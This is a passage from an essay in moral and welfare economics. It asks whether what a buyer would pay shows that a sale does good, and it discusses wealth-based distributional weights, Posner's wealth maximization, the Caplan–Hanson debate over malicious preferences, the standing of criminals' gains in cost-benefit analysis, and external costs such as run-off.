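None of this shows that the poorer gardener should end up with the bottle. Suppose the shop gives it to him, and he would sell it for anything over $70. The richer gardener offers him $85. He accepts because he prefers the money, and both of them are better off than if he had kept the bottle. Her higher bid showed that they could both gain if she got the bottle and he got enough of her money, but not that things go better if she gets the bottle and he gets nothing.

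### Who pays

In *Willingness to Pay* (2021), the law professor Oren Bar-Gill worked out how badly the measure can mislead a government. He imagines a government that can fund only one of two policies, one that helps a richer person and one that helps a poorer person, and that chooses the policy whose beneficiary would pay more. He then asks how much smaller the richer person's benefit could be than the poorer person's while she was still willing to pay more.

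Bar-Gill uses the logarithm and American wealth data from 2016 to compare someone at the 60th percentile of wealth, who has about $170,000, with someone at the 40th, who has about $50,000. The government might choose the richer person's policy even if the poorer person's would do 3 to 17 times as much good, depending on the size of the benefits. When he compares the 70th percentile (about $280,000) with the 30th (about $19,000), the richer person has 14.7 times as much wealth, and the rejected policy might do about 14 to 200 times as much good.

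For small benefits, the error is roughly the ratio of the two people's wealth, as we would expect from the gardeners' case. It is larger for big benefits because the poorer person reaches the limit of what he can pay. Bar-Gill assumes that nobody will pay an amount that would leave them with less than they need for subsistence, which he sets at about $13,500. So the person with $19,000 can never offer more than about $5,500, even for something that would transform his life. The richer person can offer the same amount using 2 percent of her wealth.

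However, Bar-Gill argues that these errors arise only when someone else pays for the policy, as when taxpayers fund better schools. A rule that requires airbags is different if manufacturers pass the cost on to the people who buy the cars. If poor drivers would not pay the extra cost, they probably need the money for rent or food, and the government needs to know that. So Sunstein's reasoning about Paretoville also applies to a society with rich and poor people, provided that those who benefit also bear the cost.

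Often the beneficiaries of a rule bear only part of its cost. In Sunstein's example, a drinking water rule would cost $50 per person and remove a risk that its beneficiaries would each pay $20 to avoid. They pay only $5 of the cost, and the rest comes out of the water companies' profits or their employees' wages. The rule is inefficient by $30 per person. But each beneficiary gains $15 while others lose $45 per beneficiary, so on the logarithmic assumption the rule increases total welfare if those others are more than three times as rich. The companies' shareholders may be that rich, but their employees are much less likely to be.

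Sunstein thinks air pollution rules in California may have worked similarly. In 1980, people in the state's wealthier areas were exposed to 25 percent less nitrogen dioxide than those in poorer areas. By 1998 the levels were essentially equal, and the air had improved everywhere. People buying new cars bore much of the cost, paying between $1,000 and $2,000 for equipment that reduced pollution, and many poor people avoided this expense. This means we cannot tell whether the rules increased welfare just by adding up what everyone would have paid, though Sunstein does not claim it proves that they did.

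Governments sometimes avoid the problem by assigning a benefit the same value for everyone. American agencies do this with the risk of death, using an average called the value of a statistical life. Bar-Gill thinks this is an improvement when taxpayers are paying. Suppose one policy would save 1,000 rich people and another would save 2,000 poor people. Valuing the policies by what each group would pay might favor the first, but a uniform value favors the second.

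If the beneficiaries are paying, though, using the average can hurt them. Suppose the person with $19,000 would pay $20 for a small reduction in risk. On the logarithmic assumption, the person with $280,000 would pay $294 for the same reduction, and the average is $157. A regulator who relied on the average might make the poorer person pay $150 for a reduction he values at only $20.

### Is wealth worth anything in itself?

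So far, we have treated money as valuable only for what it does for people. In the 1970s, Posner argued that resources should go to whoever is willing and able to pay the most for them, a goal he called wealth maximization. He counted both money and the buyer's share of the surplus as wealth.

According to Posner, the main difference between wealth maximization and utilitarianism is that wealth maximization is based on people's productive work for others rather than their capacity for pleasure. This has some appeal if the richer gardener earned her $1,000,000 by making things other people wanted, because her bid then reflects what she did for them as well as how much she dislikes weeds. But she could make the same bid with inherited money.

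The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin attacked Posner's goal in *Is Wealth a Value?* (1980). In his main example, Derek has a book that he would sell for $2, and Amartya would pay $3 for it. A tyrant takes the book and gives it to Amartya without compensating Derek, which costs less than haggling would have. Social wealth has increased because the book has gone to the person who would pay more for it.

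Dworkin argues that the gain in wealth does not make the society better in any respect, which is a stronger claim than that the injustice to Derek outweighs the gain. This rules out both the view that wealth is the only thing that makes a society better and the more moderate view that wealth is one good among several. On the moderate view, the transfer would improve the society in at least one way, even if it made the society worse overall.

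That conclusion seems right about wealth, but the example doesn't say why Amartya would pay more. If it is only because he is richer, it is hard to see what anyone has gained. If he and Derek are equally rich and he would pay more because he would enjoy the book more, someone who cares about welfare can say the transfer did some good, however wrong it was. Even then, the good is Amartya's enjoyment, and the extra $1 is only evidence of it.

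Dworkin anticipates the reply that Posner recommended voluntary sales, not tyrants. In his account, Posner and his allies favor markets because a voluntary sale is good evidence that both parties prefer what they got to what they gave up. Where bargaining is too expensive, they want courts to imitate the market. Suppose a candy maker's noisy machine disturbs the doctor next door. Stopping the machine would cost the candy maker $10, and letting it run would cost the doctor $9. If bargaining would cost more than $1, a court that maximizes wealth should let the machine run, and it need not make the candy maker pay the doctor anything. On this view the doctor, like Derek, cannot complain that there was no voluntary sale, as long as the court has the figures right.

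Posner replied in *The Value of Wealth* (1980). In a passage quoted in Yew-Kwang Ng's *Posner's Wealth Maximization for Welfare Maximization* (2016), he maintained that wealth maximization explains many rules of the common law and is "an ethically attractive guide to social policy". He also appealed to consent, a different kind of justification. Wealth maximization could be a useful guide without being a value in itself. In the essay that Dworkin was criticizing, Posner had already acknowledged that few people regard it as the supreme social value, but added that few regard it as trivial and that it is sometimes the only value at stake. By 1985, according to Ng, he was calling it an incomplete guide, and he later moved toward treating wealth as a means to other ends.

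Ng gives another reason to doubt that wealth could be an ultimate value. A society's total wealth can depend on who owns what. Suppose a society has 100 units of food and 100 of clothing. If everything belongs to someone who thinks a unit of food is worth two of clothing, the society's wealth is equivalent to 150 units of food. If it all belongs to someone with the opposite tastes, the same goods are equivalent to 300 units of food. Ng thinks this matters little in practice, since most decisions are too small to change relative prices much. That is a good reason to accept wealth as a rough measure, but it doesn't seem to support treating wealth as valuable for its own sake.

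Dworkin distinguishes three ways in which wealth could be a means to other improvements. It might lead to them automatically, for instance by relieving poverty. It might merely give a society the resources to make them, if it chose to. Or it might be a convenient target, because societies that aim at wealth end up happier than societies that aim directly at happiness. To defend a particular sale in any of these ways, we would have to say who ends up with the gains and what they do with them.

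### Leaving redistribution to the tax system

Many economists accept all this and still think we should add up dollars without adjusting them. Ng holds that governments should treat "a dollar as a dollar" in specific decisions and pursue equality through general policies such as taxes and benefits. He argues that this would make every income group better off than if governments tried to redistribute through each decision.

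To see why this might be true, suppose a law requires shops to offer scarce weedkiller to their poorest customers first. Earning more moves people back in the queue, which discourages work as a tax does. The law also directs weedkiller to people who would rather have the money. A tax that redistributed just as much would discourage work too, but it would not misdirect the weedkiller, because a richer gardener could buy the bottle and a poorer one could spend the money on something he wanted more.

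The argument even applies to Jenkins, who would pay only $20 for the change to her workplace. If her employer gave her $100 in cash instead of spending $150 on the change, the employer would save $50 and she would seem to be better off too. But this assumes that she would accept about as little to go without the change as she would pay to get it. She offers only $20 because she has hardly any money. If the law gave her a right to the change, she might refuse to give it up for $150, or even $1,000, since her job depends on it. The two sums are probably close for a bottle of weedkiller, so cash is a good substitute, but they may be very far apart for something that would transform a poor person's life.

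A more obvious difficulty is that the redistribution has to happen. Ng himself says that maximizing wealth is not enough and that governments must also promote equality. If nobody gives Jenkins the $100, she doesn't benefit from the fact that somebody could have. Bar-Gill adds that the problem can get worse over time. When governments choose policies by what each beneficiary would pay, the choices tend to favor the rich, who can then pay more for the next policy. The growing inequality then makes willingness to pay a worse guide to welfare.

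Ng's argument is also about how governments should make decisions, not how much a buyer benefits. Even if he is right that officials should count the gardeners' dollars equally, the richer gardener still doesn't gain more from the bottle. Similarly, a company that defends a luxury product by pointing to its customers' very high bids may have a good reply to someone who wants to ban it, but the bids don't show that the product does more good than something cheaper for poorer people.

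### Official weights in 2026

The alternative is to give more weight to dollars that go to people with lower incomes. HM Treasury's *The Green Book 2026* (2026), the British government's manual for assessing spending proposals, provides for this. A group's weight is the ratio of the national median income to the group's median income, raised to the power of 1.3. Both incomes are first adjusted for household size and makeup. A gain of £100 to a group with half the national median income counts as about £246, while the same gain to a group with twice the median counts as about £41.

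HM Treasury asks officials to estimate effects on welfare when redistribution is an objective or the distributional effects are highly significant, but it does not expect them to weight every proposal. If they use weights, they must also present the unweighted results, so that ministers can see how much difference the weights make. This seems sensible given how uncertain the exponent is. The Treasury's *Green Book supplementary guidance* on discounting uses 1.0 for the corresponding figure when comparing people at different times, but also cites estimates of 1.3 and 1.5. With an exponent of 1.0, the £246 would be £200.

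To use weights, officials must also know who ends up with the benefit. The Department for Transport's *The role of distributional weights in transport appraisal* (2026) considers how benefits can pass from one market into others. For example, a new railway station in a poor district might save its residents an hour a day, but their landlords might then raise the rent. An official who weighted the saved time as a gain to poor tenants would give extra weight to money that went to the landlords.

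In November 2023, the US Office of Management and Budget (OMB) revised Circular A-4, its instructions to federal agencies on weighing the costs and benefits of regulations. The new version allowed agencies to weight benefits by income. *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4* records that it applied to proposed rules from March 2024 until OMB rescinded it in February 2025 and reinstated the 2003 version.

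The economist W. Kip Viscusi criticized the weights in *Why Office of Management and Budget's (OMB) Social Welfare Function Is Not Society's Social Welfare Function*. He called them a stark departure from analysis based on efficiency and did not find the rationale compelling. He accepted that some adjustment for distribution was desirable, but thought that these weights might reflect the Biden administration's values rather than society's. This is a fair complaint about the choice of a particular number, but leaving the dollars unweighted is also a choice, because it gives every dollar a weight of 1.

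Daniel Acland, who worked on the first weighted analysis to appear in the Federal Register, wants to keep the weights but limit them. In *Distributional weighting in benefit–cost analysis is practical and effective* (2025), he puts the elasticity between 1.2 and 2.0. Because effects on very poor people could then outweigh effects on everyone else, he allows no weight above 5 or below 0.2. He admits that these limits are arbitrary. Under them, one person's dollar could count for at most 25 times as much as another's. With that cap, the poorer gardener's gain from the bottle would count as 17.5 times the richer one's, instead of 35 times.

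For now, American agencies have moved away from even the unweighted calculation. A January 2025 order requires them to repeal ten rules for each new one and to save more than the new rule costs. The Cato Institute's *Another Trump Turn from Reaganism* argues that this effectively replaces the comparison of costs and benefits for new rules. In The Regulatory Review's *Another Blow to Regulatory Benefit-Cost Analysis* (2025), Stuart Shapiro describes an October 2025 memo listing benefits of deregulation that agencies need not quantify, including increases in "private freedom".

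Where the White House still requires the calculation, its usefulness depends on the kind of rule. Greg Leiserson and Kathleen Bryant argue in *Tax and Transfer Rules Should Be Exempt from White House Mandates* (2026) that it gives no useful guidance on many tax and transfer rules. One possible reason is that if a rule takes $100 from the richer gardener and gives it to the poorer one, the unweighted gains and losses add up to zero, regardless of how the money affects each of them.

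## Judging what the buyer wants the thing for

Suppose the woman who buys the weedkiller hates her neighbor and wants it only to pour over the roots of his fruit trees. She knows exactly what it does and is no richer than he is, so her willingness to pay needs no correction for ignorance or wealth.

The neighbor would pay $90 to save his orchard. If the buyer would pay up to $100 for the bottle, which costs $60 to make, the sale yields $100 − $60 − $90, or −$50, so it is inefficient. Now suppose she hates him more and would pay up to $200. The production cost and the neighbor's loss are the same, but the sale now yields +$50. Her greater malice alone made the sale efficient, by raising her willingness to pay above $150.

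The neighbor owns the trees, so perhaps we should ask what he would accept for losing them. If he would accept no less than $300, the sale is inefficient even if she would pay $200. But it becomes efficient again if she hates him enough to pay more than $360.

This result depends on the argument's fourth premise, that every benefit counts toward making the outcome good. We could avoid the result by denying that she benefits, on the ground that spite is bad for the person who feels it, but she may get exactly what she wanted and enjoy the sight of the dead trees for years. Even if that makes her life better, it doesn't obviously make the world better.

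### Six trillion Nazis

The economists Bryan Caplan and Robin Hanson argued about this on April 14, 2009, in a public debate called "Liberty Versus Efficiency", with Hanson defending efficiency. In *The Caplan-Hanson Debate*, Caplan recounts telling the audience that Hanson had recently said "the main problem" with the Holocaust was that there weren't enough Nazis. Caplan gave an example in which six trillion Nazis would each pay $1 to make the Holocaust happen, and six million Jews would each pay $100,000 to prevent it. The Nazis would then value it at $6 trillion and the Jews would value preventing it at $600 billion, so the Holocaust would produce a surplus of $5.4 trillion.

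In the orchard case, one person's malice had to become very strong. Here there are so many Nazis that each need care no more about genocide than about a cheap snack.

Caplan's other example is a world containing only a slave trader, 10,000 penniless orphan slaves and a millionaire cannibal named Hannibal. The trader has no use for the orphans but likes money. According to Caplan, Hanson's view implies that the best outcome is for Hannibal to buy all the orphans and eat them.

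Hannibal wins partly because he is rich. The orphans cannot bid for their lives, so adjusting for wealth would help them a great deal. But it might not help the Nazis' victims, because if the six trillion Nazis were poorer than the people they wanted to kill, the adjustment would make each Nazi's dollar count for more.

Hanson could have rejected the arithmetic by using his own definition of loss. In *On Liberty vs. Efficiency*, on his blog Overcoming Bias, he measured a person's loss from a change by the compensation that would make them indifferent to it. On that definition, the victims' loss is what they would accept in return for being murdered, rather than what they could pay to prevent it, and for most people no sum would be enough. Neither the genocide nor Hannibal's dinner would then be efficient. But this would not solve the problem for lesser harms. Most people would accept some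 finite sum for losing an orchard or putting up with an insult, and enough strangers who would each pay $1 to see them suffer could together exceed that sum.

Hanson did not take this way out. Caplan reports in *Are Grotesque Hypotheticals Cheap Shots?* that Hanson, when pressed, accepted both conclusions and objected mainly that the examples had little to do with actual policy. Caplan replied that strange cases test moral theories the way controlled experiments test physical ones. He quoted the philosopher Michael Huemer, who argues that if a theory implies an act would be right in an imagined situation, and the act would surely be wrong there, then the theory is false, even though nobody has ever been in that situation.

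The reasoning is sound if the situation is possible and we can trust our judgment about it. There could in principle be six trillion Nazis, so a defender of efficiency has to say that our judgment is unreliable when the numbers are that large. That is not absurd, since nobody can picture a trillion people. But the orchard case has the same structure and involves only three people and a bottle.

Other ways of measuring outcomes share this problem with money. In *Haunted By the Hitler Hypothetical*, Caplan observed that all consequentialists, who judge acts by their results, endorse monstrous acts in weird enough hypotheticals. If we added up happiness instead of dollars, the slight pleasure that six trillion people each took in a murder might still outweigh the victim's loss.

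### Hanson's replies

Hanson's main defense, in *Efficient Isn't Moral* (also on Overcoming Bias), is that efficiency is meant for finding deals that tend to get everyone more of what they want, not for choosing moral acts. He argues that people in a dispute need an adviser they can all trust, and that an adviser who ignores one party's wants has taken a side. He would therefore include the wants of racists and slave owners, along with those of animals and people who do not exist yet.

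A single efficient policy may still hurt someone. Hanson argued in a post before the debate that people could agree to follow economists' advice across many disputes, so that their gains and losses would tend to even out and everyone could expect to come out ahead. Writing on Econlib (2009) the day after the debate, Caplan objected that "everyone" covers more than six billion people, including some who have very odd preferences and are already extremely satisfied. It isn't credible that all of them would gain. Genocide raises a simpler objection, since the victims will not be alive to benefit from later deals.

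Hanson's defense works well for disputes over noise or land, where the parties have to go on living together. But it does not try to show that efficient outcomes are morally good, and Hanson thinks people who treat efficiency as morality are seriously confused. If what customers would pay does not measure moral value, a seller cannot cite it to answer a moral criticism. Hanson adds, correctly, that what is right and what is efficient conflict only when some people do not want what is right, and the woman with the weedkiller is one of those people.

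He also argues that other people's disapproval protects the victims. Many people would be offended if racists got what they wanted, and their preference counts too. If there is enough offense, an efficient deal will not give the racists much. In the orchard case, if 60 people on the street are disgusted by the plan and would each pay $1 to stop it, the total falls from +$50 to −$10.

This makes the verdict depend on who finds out and how they feel about it. If nobody else finds out, the total stays at +$50. If those 60 people share her hatred and would each pay $1 to see the trees die, it rises to +$110. *A Liberal Theory of Social Welfare*, by the law professor Howard Chang (2000), discusses a similar case from the philosopher Bernard Williams, in which a prejudiced majority lives alongside a small minority and finds "even the knowledge of its presence" disagreeable. Counting offense would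 help the majority drive the minority out. The reply also seems to get the explanation backwards. The disgusted people on the street want to stop the poisoning because they think it is wrong, and most of them would think it just as wrong if nobody else minded.

In another post, Hanson explained that he was talking about which outcomes are good, not which acts are right, and that he had set aside the question of when it is wrong to do good. On this view, selling the weedkiller might improve the outcome and still be wrong. This position is coherent, but it means that efficiency cannot show that a sale is permissible. It also still implies that the world is better when the trees die, if the buyer hates their owner enough.

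However, Hanson defends a weaker principle in that post. He claims only that giving one person more of what they want, without giving anyone else less of what they want, is usually an improvement, provided that "no other special considerations apply". In the orchard case, the neighbor gets less of what he wants, and her malice may well be a special consideration, so someone could accept Hanson's principle and still refuse to count her $200.

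### Expecting malice to lose

We could count antisocial preferences like any others and expect the harm to outweigh them. The philosopher R. M. Hare took this view. As Chang recounts, Hare accepted that if a Nazi's desire to be rid of Jews were intense enough to outweigh all their suffering, it ought to be satisfied. But he thought it obvious that no actual Nazi had a desire that intense. He believed our ordinary moral principles suit the situations we are likely to meet, so we should not expect them to guide us in fantastic ones.

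In everyday life, Hare is probably right that the losses to others outweigh the buyer's gain. An orchard takes years to grow, so the neighbor has to live without his trees long after the buyer has stopped enjoying their destruction. Other people with orchards will start to worry as well. The law professors Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell, whom Chang quotes, similarly suggest that other people's losses will exceed a sadist's gain. They add that policies that frustrate such preferences may change them, so that welfare rises in the long run.

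Chang objected that the desires need not be fantastically intense if enough people hold them and there are few enough victims. Harsanyi, himself a utilitarian, drew the same conclusion about the ratio of Nazis to Jews. Chang also gave less exotic examples, such as racial segregation, immigration restrictions and laws that discriminate against gay people. When the other costs and benefits are nearly equal, counting intolerant preferences could decide the matter. And if opposing bigotry is justified only because bigots may change, it would not be justified if they were never going to change.

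The economics blog Offsetting Behaviour offers a more practical defense, using Lorraine Hansberry's play *A Raisin in the Sun*, in which a Black family buys a house in a white neighborhood and the neighbors offer them money to stay away. The critic Gurri had argued that standard economics treats the family as imposing a cost on the neighbors and would therefore tax the family for moving in. The blog replies that the neighbors could just as well be taxed for the cost they impose on the family. More importantly, these neighbors had to offer their own money, whereas people can vote to keep others out at almost no expense to themselves.

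The blog cites Jennifer Roback's research on streetcars in the American South. Many white passengers wanted segregated cars, but their preference was weak, and they would not pay enough in fares to cover the extra running costs and the loss of Black passengers. The companies therefore did not provide segregated cars until governments required them to, at which point white passengers no longer had to pay for their preference.

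This is a good reason to make people pay for what they want instead of letting them vote for it. But comparing two ways of making decisions doesn't show that an outcome is good when bigots do pay enough. The blog condemns the neighbors and acknowledges that a rich minority with strong prejudices could produce the opposite result. The blog also assumes that the family took the money, but in the play they refuse it and move in.

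### Leaving malice out

In his essay in Sen and Williams's *Utilitarianism and beyond* (1982), Harsanyi proposed that social utility, the total he thought morality should maximize, exclude all antisocial preferences, including sadism, envy, resentment and malice. He saw that counting only informed preferences would not remove malice, because a careful, well-informed person can still be cruel.

His reason was that utilitarian morality rests on goodwill toward everyone, and goodwill toward one person can't oblige us to help him hurt another out of malice. A malicious person still belongs to the moral community, but "not with his whole personality". So the buyer's interest in her health, her dinner and her own garden counts as much as anyone else's, but her wish to see the orchard die doesn't count. The total for the bottle is then −$60 − $90 = −$150, however much she would pay. If $30 of the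 $200 reflects a real wish to clear her own path, we should count that $30, which makes the total −$120.

Harsanyi moves quickly from what we are obliged to help with to what counts as good. Perhaps we have no duty to help her, but the outcome is better in one respect if she succeeds. Amartya Sen's comparison of two societies, which Chang describes, is more directly about what counts as good. In one society, the government takes some of a rich person's wealth and gives it to a poor person. In the other, the government lets the poor person torture the rich one for pleasure. Suppose each person ends up as well off in the second society as in the first. Anyone who looks only at how much people gain and lose has to rate the two equally. Most of us think the second is worse, so we must care about where a gain comes from.

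In *Laundering preferences*, the philosopher Robert Goodin (1995) considers a starving person who might get either food or the chance to indulge his sadism. People often conclude from such cases that we need rights to protect victims from other people's preferences. Goodin thinks that before retreating from utility to rights, we should see whether we can "launder" the preferences by looking at what underlies them. As Chang explains, Goodin filters out certain preferences before adding up the rest, and he looks for grounds for this filtering in the decision to add up preferences in the first place.

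Dworkin instead distinguished personal preferences, which concern what someone gets for himself, from external preferences, which concern what other people get. In his example, a white applicant might favor a law school that excludes Black students because it improves his own chances of getting in, which is a personal preference, or because he despises Black people, which is an external one. Dworkin thought a defensible utilitarianism would ignore external preferences, because counting them makes a person's chances depend partly on how much others respect or like him. He called this a form of double counting. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart replied that ignoring them looks more like undercounting, since some of what people want is then left out.

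Dworkin's better argument was that a Nazi, besides wanting things for himself, wants Jews' preferences to count for less, and that utilitarians cannot give weight to that wish while holding that everyone's preferences count equally. Chang doubts that this is strictly a contradiction. Utilitarians could reject a political theory and still think they should satisfy the preferences of people who believe it. But they would then have to make some people worse off to carry out a theory they think is false.

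Dworkin's rule excludes kindness as well as hatred, and even a person's wish to consume less so that others can have more. Chang points out that a planner who followed it would see no benefit in the satisfaction that environmentalists get from recycling, and might try to make them recycle less. Kaplow and Shavell describe an opera singer whose fee is too low to make singing worthwhile for her, but who performs because she loves to please the audience. If that pleasure doesn't count, she shouldn't perform.

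Chang would count moral convictions insofar as they shape what people want for their own lives, but not insofar as they concern how others live or fare. We would count what a vegetarian would pay for a meal without meat, but not what she would pay to stop her neighbor from eating a steak. This seems a better rule than Dworkin's, and it still excludes the wish to kill the orchard.

Chang also explains why giving malice a low weight is not enough. In Caplan's example, if we count each Nazi's dollar as ten cents, their $6 trillion becomes $600 billion. That equals what their victims would pay, so one more Nazi would make the Nazis' total larger.

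### Kaplow and Shavell against exclusion

In a 1987 book, Shavell suggested that the pleasure of battering someone might not count toward social welfare. He and Kaplow later became the best-known opponents of excluding such pleasures. In *Fairness Versus Welfare*, Kaplow and Shavell (2003) hold that we should judge policies entirely by their effects on people's well-being, which they define to include anything that people value. If people feel better knowing that vicious criminals get what they deserve, that counts too. They argue that an analyst's opinion of what people ought to value does not change what matters to them.

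They also argue that anyone who gives weight to something other than well-being must sometimes prefer an outcome that is worse for everyone. To apply this to malice, suppose that the woman who would pay $200 offers the neighbor $110 to let her kill his trees, and that he would have accepted $90. She buys the bottle for $80. She is $10 better off, the neighbor and the seller are each $20 better off, and nobody else cares. If we exclude her malice, the total is still −$150, and we have to call the result worse even though all three prefer it.

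Chang responded by giving unanimous preferences priority and excluding malice only where people's preferences conflict. Killing the orchard would then count as an improvement if she paid the neighbor to allow it, but not if she poisoned it without his permission. Kaplow and Shavell objected that rules of this kind can rank outcomes in a circle. To see how this could happen with the orchard, suppose she could also secretly poison half of it without paying the neighbor, which would be worth $100 to her and cost him $45.

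- Leaving the orchard alone is better than secretly poisoning half of it, because he objects and her malice doesn't count.
- Secretly poisoning half is better than paying to poison it all. She prefers the first and he prefers the second, so they disagree, and without her malice the first loses $105 and the second $150.
- Paying to poison it all is better than leaving it alone, because everyone prefers it.

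So every option is worse than one of the others. This is a serious problem for anyone who wants a rule for ranking all possible policies. We can avoid it by excluding malice even when everyone agrees. We would then say that the paid poisoning makes the outcome worse, but that the neighbor's agreement may make it permissible. We would also have to give up the claim that a change is good whenever it gives everyone more of what they prefer. That seems acceptable if we already doubt that satisfying a spiteful desire is worth anything.

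### Pleasure in harm as a bad thing

We could hold that her malicious pleasure makes the outcome worse, instead of giving it no weight. The table compares the three treatments when she poisons the whole orchard without paying the neighbor. The last column subtracts a dollar for every dollar she would pay, which is an arbitrary rate.

| Her willingness to pay | Count malice | Exclude it | Treat it as bad |
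|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | −$50 | −$150 | −$250 |
| $200 | +$50 | −$150 | −$350 |

To see whether we believe the last column, we need a case where her pleasure causes no harm. In one such case, lightning burns down the orchard, and a man across the road charges her $20 to watch from his roof. The neighbor never finds out that she watched. If we count her pleasure as good, the sale improves the world. If we exclude it, her pleasure makes no difference. If we treat it as bad, her pleasure makes the world worse.

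The utilitarian philosopher J. J. C. Smart denied that any pleasure is bad in itself, even a sadist's. Chang reports that Smart thought sadists disgust us because they invariably do harm in the world as we know it. On this view, we react badly to the woman on the roof because people like her are dangerous. That may be part of the explanation, but many people would still find her enjoyment ugly even if they were certain she would never hurt anyone. The law professor Larry Alexander distinguishes preferences that are immoral in themselves from those that are immoral only because of what happens when people act on them. Her preference could be immoral in itself, but we would need a further argument to show that satisfying it makes the world worse.

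If malicious pleasure is bad, then the slight pleasure of six trillion people at hearing of a murder might add up to something worse than the murder itself. This is odd, because what is terrible about a murder is mainly what happens to the victim. Excluding malice avoids both this result and Caplan's, because the number of malicious people then makes the outcome neither better nor worse.

### Who draws the line

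Excluding malice requires someone to decide what counts as malicious. Harsanyi knew he had not settled this. In the same essay, he mentions the German philosopher Leonard Nelson, who distinguished legitimate interests from illegitimate ones but gave no clear criterion. Harsanyi thought a satisfactory theory of the difference would be a major step forward. His own list raises doubts because it includes resentment. A woman who resents her employer for cheating her might pay a lawyer partly to see him suffer for it.

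The danger is that people will call a preference antisocial just because they dislike it. Offsetting Behaviour warns that once we stop relying on what people will pay, we have to choose among competing values, and that voters will probably make that choice. The voters who required segregated streetcars would have disagreed with Harsanyi about which preferences are antisocial.

Still, we can settle some cases without judging anyone's way of life, by asking whether the buyer would want the product even if it harmed nobody. The woman with the weedkiller would not, because she is buying it only to harm her neighbor. A gardener whose spray drifts over the fence would be happy to use one that didn't. Someone who likes loud music, ugly hats or unusual sex does not usually want them because they upset other people. The test won't settle every case of resentment, and it relies on knowing why people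 buy things, which we can't learn from the price. But a critic cannot use it to exclude a preference just because he finds it distasteful.

### Whether criminals' gains have standing

Economists face a similar question when they assess laws and public projects. They say a person or preference has "standing" if it counts in the analysis. In *The concept of standing in benefit-cost analysis*, Zerbe (2018) separates whose preferences count (such as whether to include foreigners) from which preferences count (such as whether to include the gains from crime). In *The issue of standing in cost-benefit analysis*, Whittington and MacRae (1986) conclude that analysts cannot always resolve such problems but should deal with them more openly.

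The economist Gary Becker included criminals' gains in his 1968 model of crime. Miceli (2021) explains in *Should Offenders' Gains Be Counted?* that Becker regarded crime as one of many activities that harm others, like pollution. If catching offenders is certain and costs nothing, the best fine on this approach equals the harm. The woman who would pay $200 could then buy the bottle for $80, kill the trees, pay a $90 fine and still be $30 better off. Economists would call this an efficient crime. If we exclude her gain, we would want a fine above $120 to deter her.

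George Stigler questioned in 1970 whether there was any evidence that society places a positive value on what people get from murder, rape or arson. Lewin and Trumbull argued in 1990 that calling conduct criminal already implies a judgment that it has no social value. In *Who has standing in cost-benefit analysis?* (1990), Trumbull proposed settling such questions by examining the value assumptions behind cost-benefit analysis, a method that is useful only to the extent that people generally accept those assumptions. Few people would accept an analysis that counted an arsonist's enjoyment of the fire as a benefit.

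David Friedman disagreed. He argued that if we begin by sorting people into the deserving and the undeserving, we assume the moral conclusions we hoped to draw from the economics. This is a strong objection to using the criminal law to decide whose gains count, and then using the result to justify the criminal law. It is weaker against someone who never expected economics to supply the moral conclusions.

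Miceli develops Friedman's side with an example about straying cattle. Each steer tramples $15 worth of a farmer's crops, and the four steers that a rancher might keep are worth $40, $30, $20 and $10 to him. The best herd size is therefore three. The law could make the rancher an offender for letting cattle stray, or the farmer an offender for killing the strays. We can't tell which law is better, or how many cattle there should be, unless we count what both the rancher and the farmer gain.

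Miceli's argument shows that we should not exclude a gain just because the law forbids it. But neither the rancher nor the farmer wants to hurt the other, so the argument does not support counting gains from malice. Shavell had distinguished these two kinds of gain in 1985. He thought society places little value on the enjoyment of a victim's loss, but is more likely to credit a benefit such as reaching a destination on time.

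The difference matters most when the law is unjust. After Southern governments segregated the streetcars, a Black passenger committed an offense by sitting in a white section. If we left out offenders' gains, we would ignore what the seat was worth to her but count what white passengers would have paid to make her move. If we instead considered what each of them wanted, we would see that she wanted somewhere to sit, while many of the white passengers objected to her sitting there because of her race.

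## Counting harm that neither buyer nor seller intended

Suppose someone buys weedkiller only to clear her own path, and it works. She would pay up to $100 for a bottle that costs $60 to make, so the surplus is $40. But rain washes some of the weedkiller into a stream, where it kills fish and spoils the water for people downstream. They would pay $55 to prevent this. Once we subtract their loss, the sale leaves people $15 worse off overall, although the buyer and seller meant no harm and may not even know about the stream.

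This sale fails the argument's fifth premise, that nobody outside it loses more than the buyer and seller gain. Defenders of trade often state a similar condition. Schmidtz (2025), in *Social Entrepreneurship*, quotes the legal theorist John Hasnas, who says that an exchange increases society's wealth so long as it imposes no losses on anyone else. His condition is stricter than the fifth premise, which allows some harm to outsiders.

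An external effect is a cost or benefit that a sale causes for someone outside it, other than through prices. If the bottle also killed thistles whose seeds would have blown next door, and the neighbor would have paid $20 to be rid of them, that benefit would bring the total to +$5.

What the buyer would pay tells us nothing about these effects unless she knows and cares about them. She might pay $100 whether the run-off cost other people $55 or $5,000. Finding thousands more buyers like her would not help either, since each bottle adds to the run-off. (The victims may even be buyers themselves, as when social media users harm each other by using it.)

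A defender of willingness to pay can reply that the $55 is itself what someone would pay. This is a good reply, because the method can count harm as well as benefit. But a seller who defends a product by pointing to its customers has not counted the harm to anyone else.

### Taxes and bargains

*Four Dogmas of Environmental Economics* (Sagoff 1994) recounts the economist Arthur Pigou's classic example of an external cost. Someone builds a factory in a residential part of a city and ruins much of what made the neighborhood pleasant. The owner does not pay for this damage, so he can sell his goods for less than their full cost. Society then gets more of the goods, and less peace and quiet, than it wants.

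The usual remedy in Pigou's tradition is a tax equal to the harm. A $55 tax would raise the cost of supplying the weedkiller from $60 to $115, more than the buyer would pay. A farmer with a badly infested field who would pay $150 would still buy it, for a total gain of $150 − $60 − $55, or $35. If the government has set the tax correctly, a purchase is therefore much better evidence that the sale does more good than harm. But the farmer's tax does not help the people downstream unless someone passes the money on to them.

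Ronald Coase, another economist, pointed out that the people affected could also bargain. If bargaining cost nothing, they would reach an agreement that maximized wealth, whoever had the legal right. Suppose the gardener has a right to use the weedkiller. The people downstream could offer her and the seller $45 to call off the sale, which is more than the $40 that she and the seller would gain from it. If the people downstream have a right to clean water instead, she would have to pay them at least $55, which is more than the sale is worth. There is no sale in either case, and the law determines only whether the people downstream have to pay to prevent it.

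In practice bargaining can be expensive. If 55 households each lose $1, someone would have to work out why the fish are dying, find the gardener and collect a dollar from every household, including those that hope the others will pay. If all this cost $20, it would not be worth doing to avoid a $15 loss. The gardener would then buy the weedkiller if she had the right to use it, but not if the people downstream had the right to stop her.

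### Can a market fail?

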